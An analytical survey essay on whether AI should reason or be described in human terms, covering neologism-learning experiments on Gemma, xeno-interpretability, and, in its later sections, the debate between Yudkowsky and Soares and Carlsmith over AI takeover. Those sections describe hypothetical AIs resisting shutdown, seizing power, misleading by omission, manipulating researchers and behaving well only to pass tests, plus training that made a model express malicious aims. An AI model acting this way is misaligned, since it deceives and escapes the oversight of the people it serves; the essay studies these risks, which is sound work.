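The simplest objection is that people should judge a system by its results and ignore how it gets them. Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria and that many uses don't require AI to reason as its users do. But they reply that some people want such AI in certain settings, and that the field should be able to provide it.

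This is a weak answer to someone who thinks those people are mistaken, and it also needs qualifying as an account of what the public wants. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 participants, who thought it more important to interpret an AI's decisions when stakes were high and resources scarce, but put accuracy first. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. The juries preferred accuracy to explainability in healthcare, but valued explainability at least as much as accuracy in other settings. Both projects concern whether people can understand an AI's decisions, not whether it reasons as they do, but if people will give up an explanation for accuracy,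 they would presumably give up human-like reasoning too.

A better reply applies to decisions like kidney allocation, where no later event shows who should have had the organ. For these decisions, "accurate" can only mean something like "what this person, or this hospital, would decide on reflection", and agreement in past cases is limited evidence of that. The weighted sum matched the physician's judgment about A and B but not about C and D. If she knows that a system uses her rule, she has reason to expect it to match her judgment in untested cases.

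How much it matters that an AI reasons like its user depends on how much the user delegates to it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* analyses when it is rational to hand decisions to an agent whose values differ from one's own. Trusting the agent with every problem that might arise requires nearly perfect agreement in values and complete trust in its judgement. For a particular kind of problem, it can be best to delegate despite significant disagreement, if the agent is more accurate or has options that the person lacks. The analysis concerns values, not reasoning, but it suggests that similar reasoning matters less for a narrow task with a measurable result.

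Others object that a model that reasons like its users must be less accurate. Keswani and colleagues see no principled reason why it must, and cite the kidney model as an early sign that it doesn't always. But that example favours their view, because accuracy there means agreement with a person's own choices, which a model that reasons as she does should predict well. Whether a mole is a melanoma doesn't depend on how dermatologists reason. A system limited to their steps could not use a pattern they never look for, and might repeat their mistakes. Such limits can still help when data are scarce, because a flexible model may learn chance patterns in the sample. So reasoning like users need not reduce accuracy in predicting a person's judgements, but nobody has yet shown the same for diagnosis.

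The third objection is that nobody could collect enough data to fit a model to one person. The team suggests starting with narrow uses and asking people for their reasons, since one explanation may be as informative as many choices. The physician could state her rule about dependents in a sentence, while a program would have to infer it from a series of well-chosen pairs. This reply is convincing for a decision she makes often and always from the same few facts, but much less so for an assistant that writes to her landlord one day and plans a weekend for her bereaved father the next.

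Even a system that reasons exactly as its user does may not be what a hospital needs. When the interviewers gave all 20 participants the same two pairs of patients, 14 chose patient A in one pair and 12 did in the other. If every physician had a system that reasoned as she did, a patient's chances could depend on who was on duty. That may already be true without AI, but a hospital could reasonably prefer a single rule that it can defend to everyone on the waiting list. The case for AI that reasons like its user is stronger when the user is deciding about her own affairs.

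### Partners in thought

Most of the survey concerned AI that decides on someone's behalf, but a related research programme aims to build AI that helps people think. It grew out of *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), in which Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that machines should learn more as people do, by building causal models of the world and using an intuitive grasp of physics and psychology, instead of only finding patterns in data. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024), Collins and colleagues apply the same tools to helping people think. They argue that a good thought partner can understand us, is something we can understand, and knows enough about the world to share common ground with us.

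The first two conditions are close to the two goals that Sandis and Harper set against each other, but here a single system has to meet both. One way to build such a system would be to train language models on ever more human demonstrations, feedback and written records of human thought. Collins and colleagues instead propose designing systems that explicitly model both the person and the world and account for uncertainty, drawing on decades of behavioural research.

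None of their three conditions requires the partner to reason as its user does, and a partner that reasoned exactly like its user would be less useful. A partner that had learned the physician's rule could point out that the rule gave B's three children no more weight than A's one, and ask whether she had intended that. It would have to represent her reasoning accurately, but it could hardly raise the question if it only applied her rule. The physician might then confirm the rule or change it.

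A partner that knows how she reasons is also well placed to influence her. In *Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships*, Oktar, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that thought partners carry risks beyond those of ordinary AI tools. They sort these into real-time, individual and societal risks, and propose ways for developers and policymakers to measure and reduce them.

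## The case for describing AI reasoning in its own terms

A thought partner that questions the physician about her rule can use her own words, because the rule is hers. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim of Google DeepMind argue that human words fit a machine's concepts much less well. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. They therefore treat interpretability as a communication problem, in which people have to convey their own concepts to machines and learn the concepts machines use. They think both tasks call for new words.

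### Two sets of concepts

They write H for the set of human concepts and M for the set of machine concepts. Some concepts belong only to people (H − M) and some only to machines (M − H). Their example of a machine-only concept comes from a 2016 game in which the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo's 37th move astonished experts. The program may have recognised a pattern on the board that no player had thought of. But there may also have been no general concept behind the move, since AlphaGo searches through possible continuations, and a search can find a good move that fits no pattern.

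The overlap (H ∩ M) is where mistakes are easiest to make. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a single activation in a language network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Suppose that it also rose whenever a scathing review mentioned a prize. Anyone who had filed it under "sentiment" would have stopped looking for such exceptions. Hewitt and colleagues would call it sentiment with a subscript M, as a reminder that the match with the human concept is only partial. (The label still borrows the human word, and it would be of little use if it didn't.)

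A useful word must also be neither too exact nor too general. A word for the precise position of the chairs around one table would be too exact, and "thing" is too general because it applies to everything. The team therefore argues that a complete map of a network's parts would not explain the network. Biologists have mapped the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but they have not been able to understand the animal from the map alone. Testing only a system's inputs and outputs has the opposite problem, because it gives too little information to predict what the system will do next.

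### Teaching a model a new word

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it computes anything else. The team's method gives the model a new token and adjusts only that token's numbers:

1. Researchers add a token that isn't in the model's vocabulary and give it a starting embedding, either at random or copied from an existing word.
2. They put the token into otherwise ordinary requests. For each request x they supply a chosen response y_c, which fits the intended meaning, and a rejected response y_r, which doesn't.
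3. They freeze every other number in the model and adjust the new embedding E_w until the model favours the chosen responses.

In symbols, they look for the embedding that minimises the average loss over the examples D:

min over E_w of 𝔼_D [ L(x, y_c, y_r) ]

The loss L falls as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Training changes only the new word, so a user who leaves it out gets the original model. When people choose the better responses, the model learns a human concept through the word. The same method should help people learn a machine concept if the responses are chosen using the model's own ratings.

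The team tried this in three experiments on Gemma, one of Google's openly available models. In the first, they replaced "ensure" with the new word in requests to ensure that an answer was 400–600 or 600–1,000 words long. Gemma never met these limits on the test questions when the request used "ensure", but it met them much more often when the request used the new word.

The second word stood for variety. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemma to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, it nearly always answered 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a number picked at random. Guessing at random would reach 69% after 10 guesses and over 99% after 40. The researchers trained the new word on series of answers in which each answer differed from the ones before. When the request included the word, Gemma's guesses spread out and its chance of naming the number rose steeply.

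The third experiment was the only one meant to convey a concept from the machine to people. Gemma produced several answers to each request and rated them, and the team used the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to train a word for what Gemma rates as good. When the team asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. When asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, it refused, saying that hazardous ingredients could cause harm. The word combined correctly with "not", although the team had never paired the two in training.

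This showed people that Gemma rates effusive answers highly and refusals poorly, which ordinary English can already express. The test also compared the new word with its negation, but finding out whether Gemma's standard is unfamiliar would require comparing the new word with "good".

### Asking the model what the word means

In a follow-up that tested the method more thoroughly, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven kinds of answer on a small version of Gemma, then asked the model what the words meant. The model had never seen their definitions, but it described the word for deliberately wrong answers as producing incomplete or meaningless answers, "like a digital shrug".

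A model can make up a definition, so the team checked each one by putting it into the request in place of the new word. They scored the effect as the share of the distance covered between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples:

score = (result − usual behaviour) / (training examples − usual behaviour)

Gemma's usual answers, for instance, averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence training examples averaged 1.2, so a word that brought Gemma's average down to 1.2 would score 100%. The table gives the scores for the new word, for a longer English description that another model compiled from Gemma's questionnaire answers, and for the most effective synonym Gemma gave.

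| Kind of answer | New word | English description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Overuses "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refuses | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words have a higher average than the descriptions only because of one row, the answers that overuse "like". Without that row, the new words average 90% and the descriptions 92%. The habit is easy to describe in English, and the team suspects that the model compiling the description started overusing "like" instead of describing the habit.

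When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, its list included "lack". When they then asked it for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different and larger model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The team calls such words machine-only synonyms because they change models' behaviour in ways people wouldn't expect.

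This is some evidence that the models' associations differ from ours, though perhaps not by much, since a person asked for a "lack answer" might also guess that she should leave things out. Other odd synonyms probably come from the procedure. Gemma's synonyms for flattery, wrong answers and the overuse of "like" included "unique", "tiny" and "solitary", and the embeddings for all three had started as copies of the embedding for "single".

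Another experiment used a concept that people can define but can't recognise by reading. An answer counted as "likely" if Gemini gave it a clearly higher probability than it gave a reference answer. Giving the model five examples in the request produced likely answers 28% of the time, while using a new word produced them 67% of the time. When the aim was short answers, where people can see what the examples have in common, the examples worked 92% of the time and the new word 74%.

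### Whether existing words are enough

Hewitt and colleagues value new words for being short and for combining with others. Someone who thinks English already suffices could object that a longer description can replace any missing word, and they grant that some description may always be possible. But they ask the reader to imagine having to spell out what a house is every time, and point out that without the word nobody could form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

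The evidence on both points is mixed. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained a different model, Mistral 7B, on one new word for short answers and another for answers that suit a child. The first word cut the average answer from 303 words to 53, and asking for a short answer in plain English cut it to 55. For answers that suit a child, plain English closed 86% of the gap to the training examples, and the new word closed 69%. When one request used both words, the answers stayed fairly short, but the score for suiting a child dropped to 23%. The follow-up on Gemma had found that new words combined well, especially after training on more varied requests, so how well they combine may depend heavily on the training.

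*Concept Tokens* (2026) gives the other side some support. It trains the new word's embedding on definitions of a concept instead of example answers. One of the concepts was recasting, in which a language teacher repeats a learner's sentence in corrected form. The model recast more reliably when the request contained all the definitions than when it contained the new word, but with the definitions the model often neglected other instructions, such as asking the learner a follow-up question.

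Plain English had an advantage in most of these tests because the researchers had produced the training examples by describing the behaviour to another model in English. The results therefore suggest that new words are seldom necessary for telling a model what we want. They provide little evidence about concepts that originate in the model, for which a researcher might have two sets of examples and not know what distinguishes them. A new word would at least let her refer to the difference while she tried to identify it.

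### Locating a concept without translating it

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, start from that situation. Their term for a machine-native concept is "xeno-representation". Their M contains every distinction that the model represents and uses, and their H contains those members of M that people can adequately relate to concepts of their own. The xeno-representations are the remainder:

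X = M \ H

They thus use H more narrowly than Hewitt and his co-workers do, excluding human concepts that the model lacks.

Their most useful point is that researchers can identify a representation without being able to interpret it. Biologists know a good deal about the rhythm and tempo of sperm whales' calls, for instance, and much less about what the calls are for. In a model, researchers might find a pattern of activations that recurs in certain contexts, alter it, and measure what happens to the output. The test can be written as

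P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

Here Z is the internal pattern, Y is a measurable feature of the output, and "do" means the researchers set the pattern themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. They would also make random changes of the same size for comparison, because almost any large disturbance alters what a model writes. If the chosen change has a specific and repeatable effect, the pattern plays a part in the computation, whether or not anyone can say what it stands for.

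A candidate xeno-representation must also resist description, meaning that attempts to label it give weak or shifting results while the pattern itself stays the same. This condition is harder to establish than the others, because people who fail to describe a pattern may have no concept for it or may not have found the right one yet, and the two failures look alike. The team imagines a single feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes the result of a program. "Broken expectation" comes close, but the model might be tracking something more specific. If so, someone who studied enough cases might learn to recognise and name it, which would move it from X to H. All of the team's examples are hypothetical, and by their own account one of them, a pattern that makes distant tokens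 share a certain letter, can be described completely.

### More properties than descriptions

The team also argues mathematically that the possible distinctions inside a model outnumber the available descriptions. The state of a network at one point in its computation is a list of activations, z = (z₁, …, zₘ). Let Z now stand for the set of all possible states. Any subset of Z counts as a property, which the states in that subset have and the others lack. If activations can take any value on a continuous scale, Z is infinite, and by Cantor's theorem its subsets can't all be put in a list, even an endless one.

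Descriptions, by contrast, can be listed, because each is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. One could write out all the strings of length one, then length two, and so on. This holds for mathematics and computer code as much as for English. There are therefore more properties than descriptions, so some properties have no description.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has only a finite number of states, N, and 2^N properties. Three units that can each be on or off have 8 states and 256 properties. Forty such units have about 1.1 trillion states, and specifying a typical property would take about 1.1 trillion binary digits, enough to fill well over a hundred thousand books. Every property of a real network has a description, since one could list the states that have it, but most of the descriptions are far too long to use.

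None of this shows that any trained model uses a concept that people lack. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of these properties are arbitrary or noise, and that which ones a model uses is an empirical question. The same argument applies to simpler objects. The mercury in a thermometer can stand at any height within a range, so there are also more sets of heights than descriptions of them, but nobody concludes that thermometers have concepts. The argument applies equally to brains, so if it showed that a language model had thoughts nobody could put into words, it would show the same about people.

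The infinite version of the argument is also irrelevant to xeno-representations, because no real network could use a property that has no description. A real network's weights and code are a finite list of symbols that determines every distinction the network can draw, so the list is already a description, though a very long one. The finite version raises the better question of whether the distinctions a model uses have descriptions short enough for people to grasp, but counting the possibilities can't answer it.

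### Meaning without human features

A complete description of a network can be no help to someone who needs an explanation. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) tell the story of Lucie, who is refused a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. Her bank shows her a diagram of the network, with about 150,000 connections, and lets her watch the numbers pass through it, but she still can't see what makes 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness.

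The philosophers Cappelen and Dever think she is looking in the wrong place. They are externalists about meaning, which means they think that what a word or a mental state is about depends partly on its history and surroundings. Similarly, a dollar bill's value depends on what people do with it, so nobody could discover why it is valuable by examining its threads under a microscope. Lucie's bank had trained SmartCredit to match the scores human assessors gave in millions of old cases. Trained on other examples, the same starting network might have ended up predicting people's favourite films.

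Philosophers developed externalism with human beings in mind, however. On one such account, a person's visual experience represents a snake partly because the person's ancestors evolved among dangerous snakes and benefited from spotting them, but SmartCredit has no ancestors. Cappelen and Dever propose a method they call anthropocentric abstraction, which removes the features that belong only to people and keeps the more general pattern. In the snake's case, one might drop evolution but keep the idea that a past process shaped the system to respond to something. Removing too much would leave only the claim that meaning depends on some relation to the world, which is too general to be much of a theory. Where there is a choice of accounts, they favour the one that would give human interpreters the most knowledge, so their theory still serves human purposes.

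This makes them awkward allies for anyone who hopes to find alien concepts in a network's activations. They reject both the idea that AI systems must have "wildly alien contents" and the assumption that an output's meaning lies in the details of the computation. They point out that people are neural networks too, and that we have always interpreted one another without following what our neurons do.

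The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Researchers who want to know what an activation represents usually collect the texts that trigger it, so they are already looking at its connections with the world. The experiments that Pierucci and his co-workers propose would show that a pattern affects the output, and an externalist could accept that while looking elsewhere for the pattern's meaning. The book also develops its theory only for SmartCredit's final verdict. It leaves for later work the states in between, which matter most for interpretability and are where Lucie hoped to find the bank's reasons.

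### Human analogies in research

Ibrahim and Cheng make a more practical case. They argue that researchers who think of language models as people describe them badly and also overlook better ways to build, test and correct them.

Calling a model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees too readily with the user, suggests that it has a weak character. A researcher who thinks of it that way may try to fix the problem by telling the model to be more independent. If she instead describes the model's output as following the input too closely, she may see that this property could be useful elsewhere, and other researchers have used it to help people clarify their own thoughts. "Deception" similarly suggests an intention and a lasting trait. If a model is better understood as playing a role prompted by the conversation, researchers have reason to examine which roles its training data contained and how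 later training changed them.

Their most persuasive example concerns testing, where developers often give models exams written for people. Developers train the models to predict the next token, so McCoy and colleagues reasoned that performance should depend on how common a task and its answer are in written text. They found that it did, even in o1, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems step by step. Someone who interpreted a model's exam marks like a student's would have no reason to expect this, because a person who understands a method can usually apply it to an uncommon case.

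Some of the other cases are weaker. Models that read text as raw bytes instead of words and parts of words may cope better with spelling mistakes, but that is weak evidence that analogies with people had held the field back. Ibrahim and Cheng also acknowledge that analogies with human thought helped produce some of the main advances in language models, including chain of thought. They want researchers to have other ideas available and don't propose to ban these analogies.

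Very little of this requires new words. "Next-token prediction" and "how common a task is" are technical English, and Ibrahim and Cheng's suggested framework for keeping a model's behaviour within limits comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with thermostats and autopilots. Describing a machine in its own terms can mean developing new concepts or using existing engineering concepts where psychological ones don't apply. The evidence for the second approach is much better.

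### Whether scale will close the gap

Other critics accept that people and models have different concepts today but expect the difference to disappear. They argue that models went from barely producing a coherent paragraph to writing poems and working code within a few years, so they must now share more concepts with us, and larger models should share more still until no difference remains. Hewitt and colleagues reply that one meaningless word in a request can still change a model's answer drastically, for reasons nobody understands. They add that systems that outperform people will probably widen the gap, because we don't yet know how to do what such systems do.

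Neither side proves its point. The meaningless words show that there is a gap now, but not that it will last. A system can also outperform people without using unfamiliar concepts, as a pocket calculator does, and people may well understand things they couldn't have discovered, as when chess grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero. The optimists have shown that H ∩ M is growing, but M − H could be growing too. Finding that different models come to represent the world alike wouldn't prove the optimists right either, since the models might all arrive at a distinction that people lack.

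### Beliefs, desires and new kinds of attitude

A third rival would keep the framework people use every day to explain one another. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should interpret AI systems through propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of the most important attitudes in a system.

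His argument exposes a weakness in the search for concepts, whether old or new. If researchers find that a model's representations of "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Identifying a whole proposition isn't enough either. If a bank's system represents the proposition that a certain group often fails to get loans, the bank would want to know whether the system represents it as a fact or as a goal. So even if researchers had a perfect word for every member of M, they would still need to know how the model was using each one.

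This framework could easily accommodate new words. If a system uses an unfamiliar distinction, the log could give the distinction a new word and use it to record what the system represents or aims for. Chalmers also expects that researchers will have to refine "belief" and "desire", perhaps into quite different categories from the human ones. He suggests the less loaded terms "model" and "goal", which don't imply that the system has a mind and apply even to a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70.

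A more serious conflict would arise if a system's internal states didn't divide into models and goals. One small example is the bonus that the Google Maps planner learned for the Nottingham road with the open gate. The bonus has the same effect as a belief that drivers may use the road or a liking for the road, and its value gives no reason to prefer either description. Chalmers could call it a new kind of attitude, since he allows for those, but each one he added would make the log less like the explanations people give of one another. The log could say that the planner believes the gate is open, which would be easy to read but would attribute to the planner something it doesn't represent. Giving the size of the bonus instead would be accurate, but a driver could do very little with it.

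## The view that safety does not depend on human likeness

The planner can only suggest a route, so it hardly matters that nobody can put the Nottingham bonus into words. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that motives as unfamiliar as this bonus would be fatal in a system far more capable than people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), agrees that AI systems may well have strange motives but denies that disaster follows. He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and says in it that he speaks only for himself.

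### From strange drives to catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a sufficiently capable AI would know exactly what its operators meant and not care. They don't expect machines to hate us. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they call it a mistake to assume that an AI would take revenge for unpaid work, since a machine can be intelligent without whatever makes people vengeful. They also reject the idea that an AI would wipe out humanity because it misunderstood its orders.

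They use the chess computer Deep Blue to show how a machine can pursue a goal without human desires. In 1996 it offered a pawn in what the world champion, Garry Kasparov, called "a wonderful and extremely human move". Deep Blue had no passion for chess and only a crude way of judging positions. It found the move by searching an enormous number of continuations.

Carlsmith reconstructs the book's central argument in four steps:

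1. Anything like current training will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce rewarded behaviour.
2. The world that such an AI would most like is worth almost nothing by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and reshape it to suit those drives.
4. So if anyone builds a superintelligent AI this way, it will take over and destroy nearly everything people value.

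The book supports the first step with an analogy from evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but it gave them a liking for sex and rich food instead of a wish for descendants. Acting on those likings tended to produce descendants until people invented condoms and ice cream. New abilities might similarly reveal that an AI had never wanted what its developers were rewarding.

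Carlsmith doubts that the analogy with evolution is close. Evolution couldn't have made early humans want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. A language model learns what people mean by "honest" and "helpful" before its developers start rewarding it for being either, so those concepts are available to shape its motives. He also thinks that anyone who treats strange behaviour as evidence that AI is hard to make safe should treat good behaviour as evidence that it's easier. A reader commented on the essay that an AI that wanted only reward would behave well as long as it couldn't escape control. That is a fair point about an AI waiting for its chance, but it also means that good behaviour could hardly ever count as evidence against the theory.

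### Refusing harmful actions

Carlsmith still finds the first step plausible, and his main reply instead challenges an older assumption behind the second, that an AI's values must be exactly right. A system that reshapes the world as thoroughly as it can to suit values slightly different from ours may leave out something essential. Carlsmith accepts this about what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, one that people trust to optimise the future and that they cannot correct. But he doesn't think anyone should be trying to build one, because even a sovereign with perfect values would take control away from people. In a December 2025 talk, he was no more comfortable with a human in that position.

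He would rather build AI that follows instructions and rejects any action that involves resisting correction or seizing power. An honest person may refuse to tell a lie today even if she knows that refusing will lead her to tell five next week, because she isn't trying to minimise the number of lies, even her own. An AI could treat resisting shutdown the same way, ruling it out first and then choosing among the remaining actions on other grounds.

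Carlsmith calls an AI's motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, even if no person has those motives. An AI that wanted only paperclips would qualify if its concept of a paperclip were the same as ours. He therefore asks whether an AI could be safe if its concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", differed somewhat from ours.

Suppose an AI follows "schmonesty", which forbids false statements but permits misleading omissions. This AI gives the same answer as an honest one when asked whether it has finished a report. Its behavior differs only when leaving something out would mislead. The schmonest AI is safe if it never meets a case in which such an omission would be disastrous, or if what it does in those cases is odd but harmless. People also disagree about what counts as honest in unusual cases, yet they can still trust one another.

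This exposes a gap in the four steps. Strange motives imply that an AI will behave strangely on some inputs, but to reach the conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares must also show that the AI will meet those inputs and respond by seizing power.

One of their arguments on the second point is that at least one of an AI's many drives will probably be insatiable, so it could always get a little more of what it wants by using more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI some reason to take over, but that this reason may be outweighed if the AI is averse to the necessary means, afraid of failing, or fairly content as it is. These considerations would matter little if taking over were almost effortless, as he thinks the book assumes. His reply is therefore most convincing for systems of intermediate ability, which he hopes will do much of the work of making later ones safe.

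### Gorillas, school buses and cats

Carlsmith's main analogy is with programs that classify images. Someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that such a program labels it a school bus, although people still see a gorilla. The program evidently doesn't recognise things as people do, but it may still be reliable enough on ordinary photographs, including kinds that were not in its training data. Carlsmith compares the task of picking out pictures that contain a cat with that of picking out actions that fit a common-sense reading of a system's instructions. If unfamiliar processing is good enough for the first task, he sees no obvious reason why it couldn't be good enough for the second.

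He contrasts recognising cats with producing the most cat-like image possible. A system that searches for an extreme example is likely to choose one on which its concept and ours differ. Recognising cats can tolerate more error, and he thinks rejecting harmful actions is more like this task.

The analogy is weakest where the AI has a goal of its own. An image classifier gains nothing from its mistakes. A questioner at the talk made a related point, that classifiers learn but don't search. If a company told the schmonest AI to make as much money as possible over ten years, the AI would have a reason to look for profitable omissions, and it might find some that its developers had never thought to test for.

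Carlsmith counts this among the biggest problems for his approach. AI researchers call it the nearest unblocked neighbour, because a system that cannot take one route to its goal takes the closest one still open. He points out that it would also arise with a perfectly human concept of honesty, since there may be ways to seize power without lying. That is true, but people at least know roughly where the loopholes in their own concept are. Making the prohibition stronger also has a drawback, since an AI that put absolute weight on never lying might do little except reduce the chance that something it said would count as a lie.

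Some useful systems, including ones that monitor other AIs for suspicious behaviour, don't need long-term goals. The analogy suits these systems better than it suits the AI running a business, although Carlsmith admits that people will want AIs like that too.

### What unfamiliar motives would cost

Carlsmith concedes that unfamiliar motives are harder to predict, and that an AI capable of destroying the world must be far more reliable than an image classifier. At some point an AI may have its first real chance to do catastrophic harm, and its developers will have had to judge how it would behave from cases where it had no such chance. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the difference between those cases and the real one to be enormous, because a superintelligent AI would constantly be in situations unlike its training.

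Carlsmith's answer is to make an AI more capable only while it has no dangerous options, test it at that level, and then gradually allow it to do more. In the talk he compared this to getting to know an emulated human brain well before giving it an important job. It would be foolish to give it an untested intelligence drug on its first day. The plan has not yet been shown to work, and the tests would mean little if the AI behaved well only to pass them, a possibility that worries Carlsmith very much.

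He also calls it extremely dangerous to depend on AIs refusing power when they are smarter than people and have strange motives. He thinks this might work, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to fail, but he shares their alarm that anyone might have to try it. He wants earlier systems to help find an alternative, such as a way of building AI that gives people much more precise control over its motives.

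### Questions whose answers people cannot check

Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, published in January 2026 after he joined Anthropic, makes an important exception. Part of philosophy is working out how a concept applies to cases that nobody had in mind when they learned it. For example, someone with a settled view about harming people may still have to work out whether it's acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. AIs will meet many such cases, and people will want them to do what Carlsmith calls human-like philosophy, which means extending human concepts in ways that people would endorse on reflection. This resembles the cognitive alignment that Keswani and colleagues propose, since both appeal to how people would reason under better conditions.

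In science, very different reasoners might arrive at the same answer because there is a fact to discover. Carlsmith thinks that some ethical questions may have no such fact behind them, and that people may still care a great deal about how an AI answers them. People may also disagree even after reflection, so developers would have to decide whose philosophy to follow.

His main example is manipulation. Brainwashing is easy to condemn, but people already disagree about whether an emotional appeal is manipulative. An AI that could predict how a person would respond to anything it said would face much harder cases. It might be unable to consult her because the situation was too complicated to explain or there was no time. Even if it could consult her, it might predict that she would approve of a plan described one way and object to the same plan described another way. It would then have to decide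 what counts as manipulation before asking her.

A superintelligent AI would presumably know what people would say on reflection, so Carlsmith thinks the harder task is getting it to act on that knowledge. Developers can check forecasts against what happens and reward the accurate ones, but they can only compare ethical judgements with other judgements. He suggests training AIs on good examples of people reasoning through real cases, and studying how the AIs extend what they've learned.

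He doesn't think this undermines his first essay, because recognising the most obviously harmful actions, such as killing everyone, takes no subtle philosophy. Developers could first build AIs that avoid those actions, then use them to work on the difficult questions. But he admits that developers may have to address manipulation sooner, since the AIs helping with that research could already manipulate the researchers. This is a large exception, because nearly everything a language model does involves telling somebody something, and a person might not notice the model steering her through the omissions that schmonesty permits.

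### Characters learned from text

The first of the four steps may also fail because training makes AI more human than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published on Anthropic's research blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to simulate many characters when it learns to predict text. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, it has to keep track of what each knows and wants. Later training selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. The model is then something like an author writing the Assistant as a character. On this view, human psychology helps predict what the Assistant will do, even if it tells us little about the model as a whole.

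The best evidence comes from the unexpected effects of training. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, a model trained to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people. They argue that a person who puts security holes in someone's code unasked is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious character. The effect disappears if the requests in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code. They compare training on such requests to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

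Researchers studying the same effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o found supporting evidence in the model's activations. One feature strongly controlled the malicious behaviour and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

Models also make mistakes that no person would make, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9 despite being able to solve advanced mathematics problems. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the limitations of the author, not the character, much as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a convincing chemist. That may be correct, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because it can explain almost any inhuman behaviour as a poor performance. Marks and colleagues acknowledge another possible bias. The representations that models keep from their initial training may be the easiest for researchers to interpret,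 which would make the models look more human than they are.

Other people think an alien agent is playing the Assistant for its own reasons. They call it a shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and depict it wearing a friendly mask. The opposite view is that the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism, which Marks and colleagues call a router, chooses between characters. For example, if developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might switch to whichever character held their attention, even though none of the characters had that aim.

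| View | What has the goals | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters | Knowing the Assistant's character is enough to predict what it pursues |
| Router | The characters and, in a limited way, the mechanism that chooses between them | The model changes character in ways that serve a goal none of the characters has |
| Alien agent | The model behind the character | The model pursues goals that are foreign to the Assistant, even when the Assistant isn't speaking |

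When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it continued the text as if the request were a line in a data file, and wrote no poem. A model trained only to predict text might do the same. This is evidence against the view that the model is an agent that pursues its own goals whenever it runs.

In the other observation, a user says he will toss a coin to decide between two tasks. Heads means a harmless probability problem, and tails a request for help with poisoning people. The text stops just before the result, so the model continues the user's words, not the Assistant's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it strongly favoured the tasks that the Assistant preferred, while the same model before its later training typically gave each result about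 an even chance.

The Assistant's preferences therefore affect text that the Assistant isn't writing. An agent behind the character could have caused this, but only if it shared the character's dislike of harmful tasks. Later training might equally have taught the model to expect events to go the Assistant's way. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to find the model consistently favouring something the Assistant has no reason to want. Marks and colleagues don't think the existing observations settle the question. They expect that much more of this training could produce goals that belong to no character, although they noticed no clear move in that direction during 2025.

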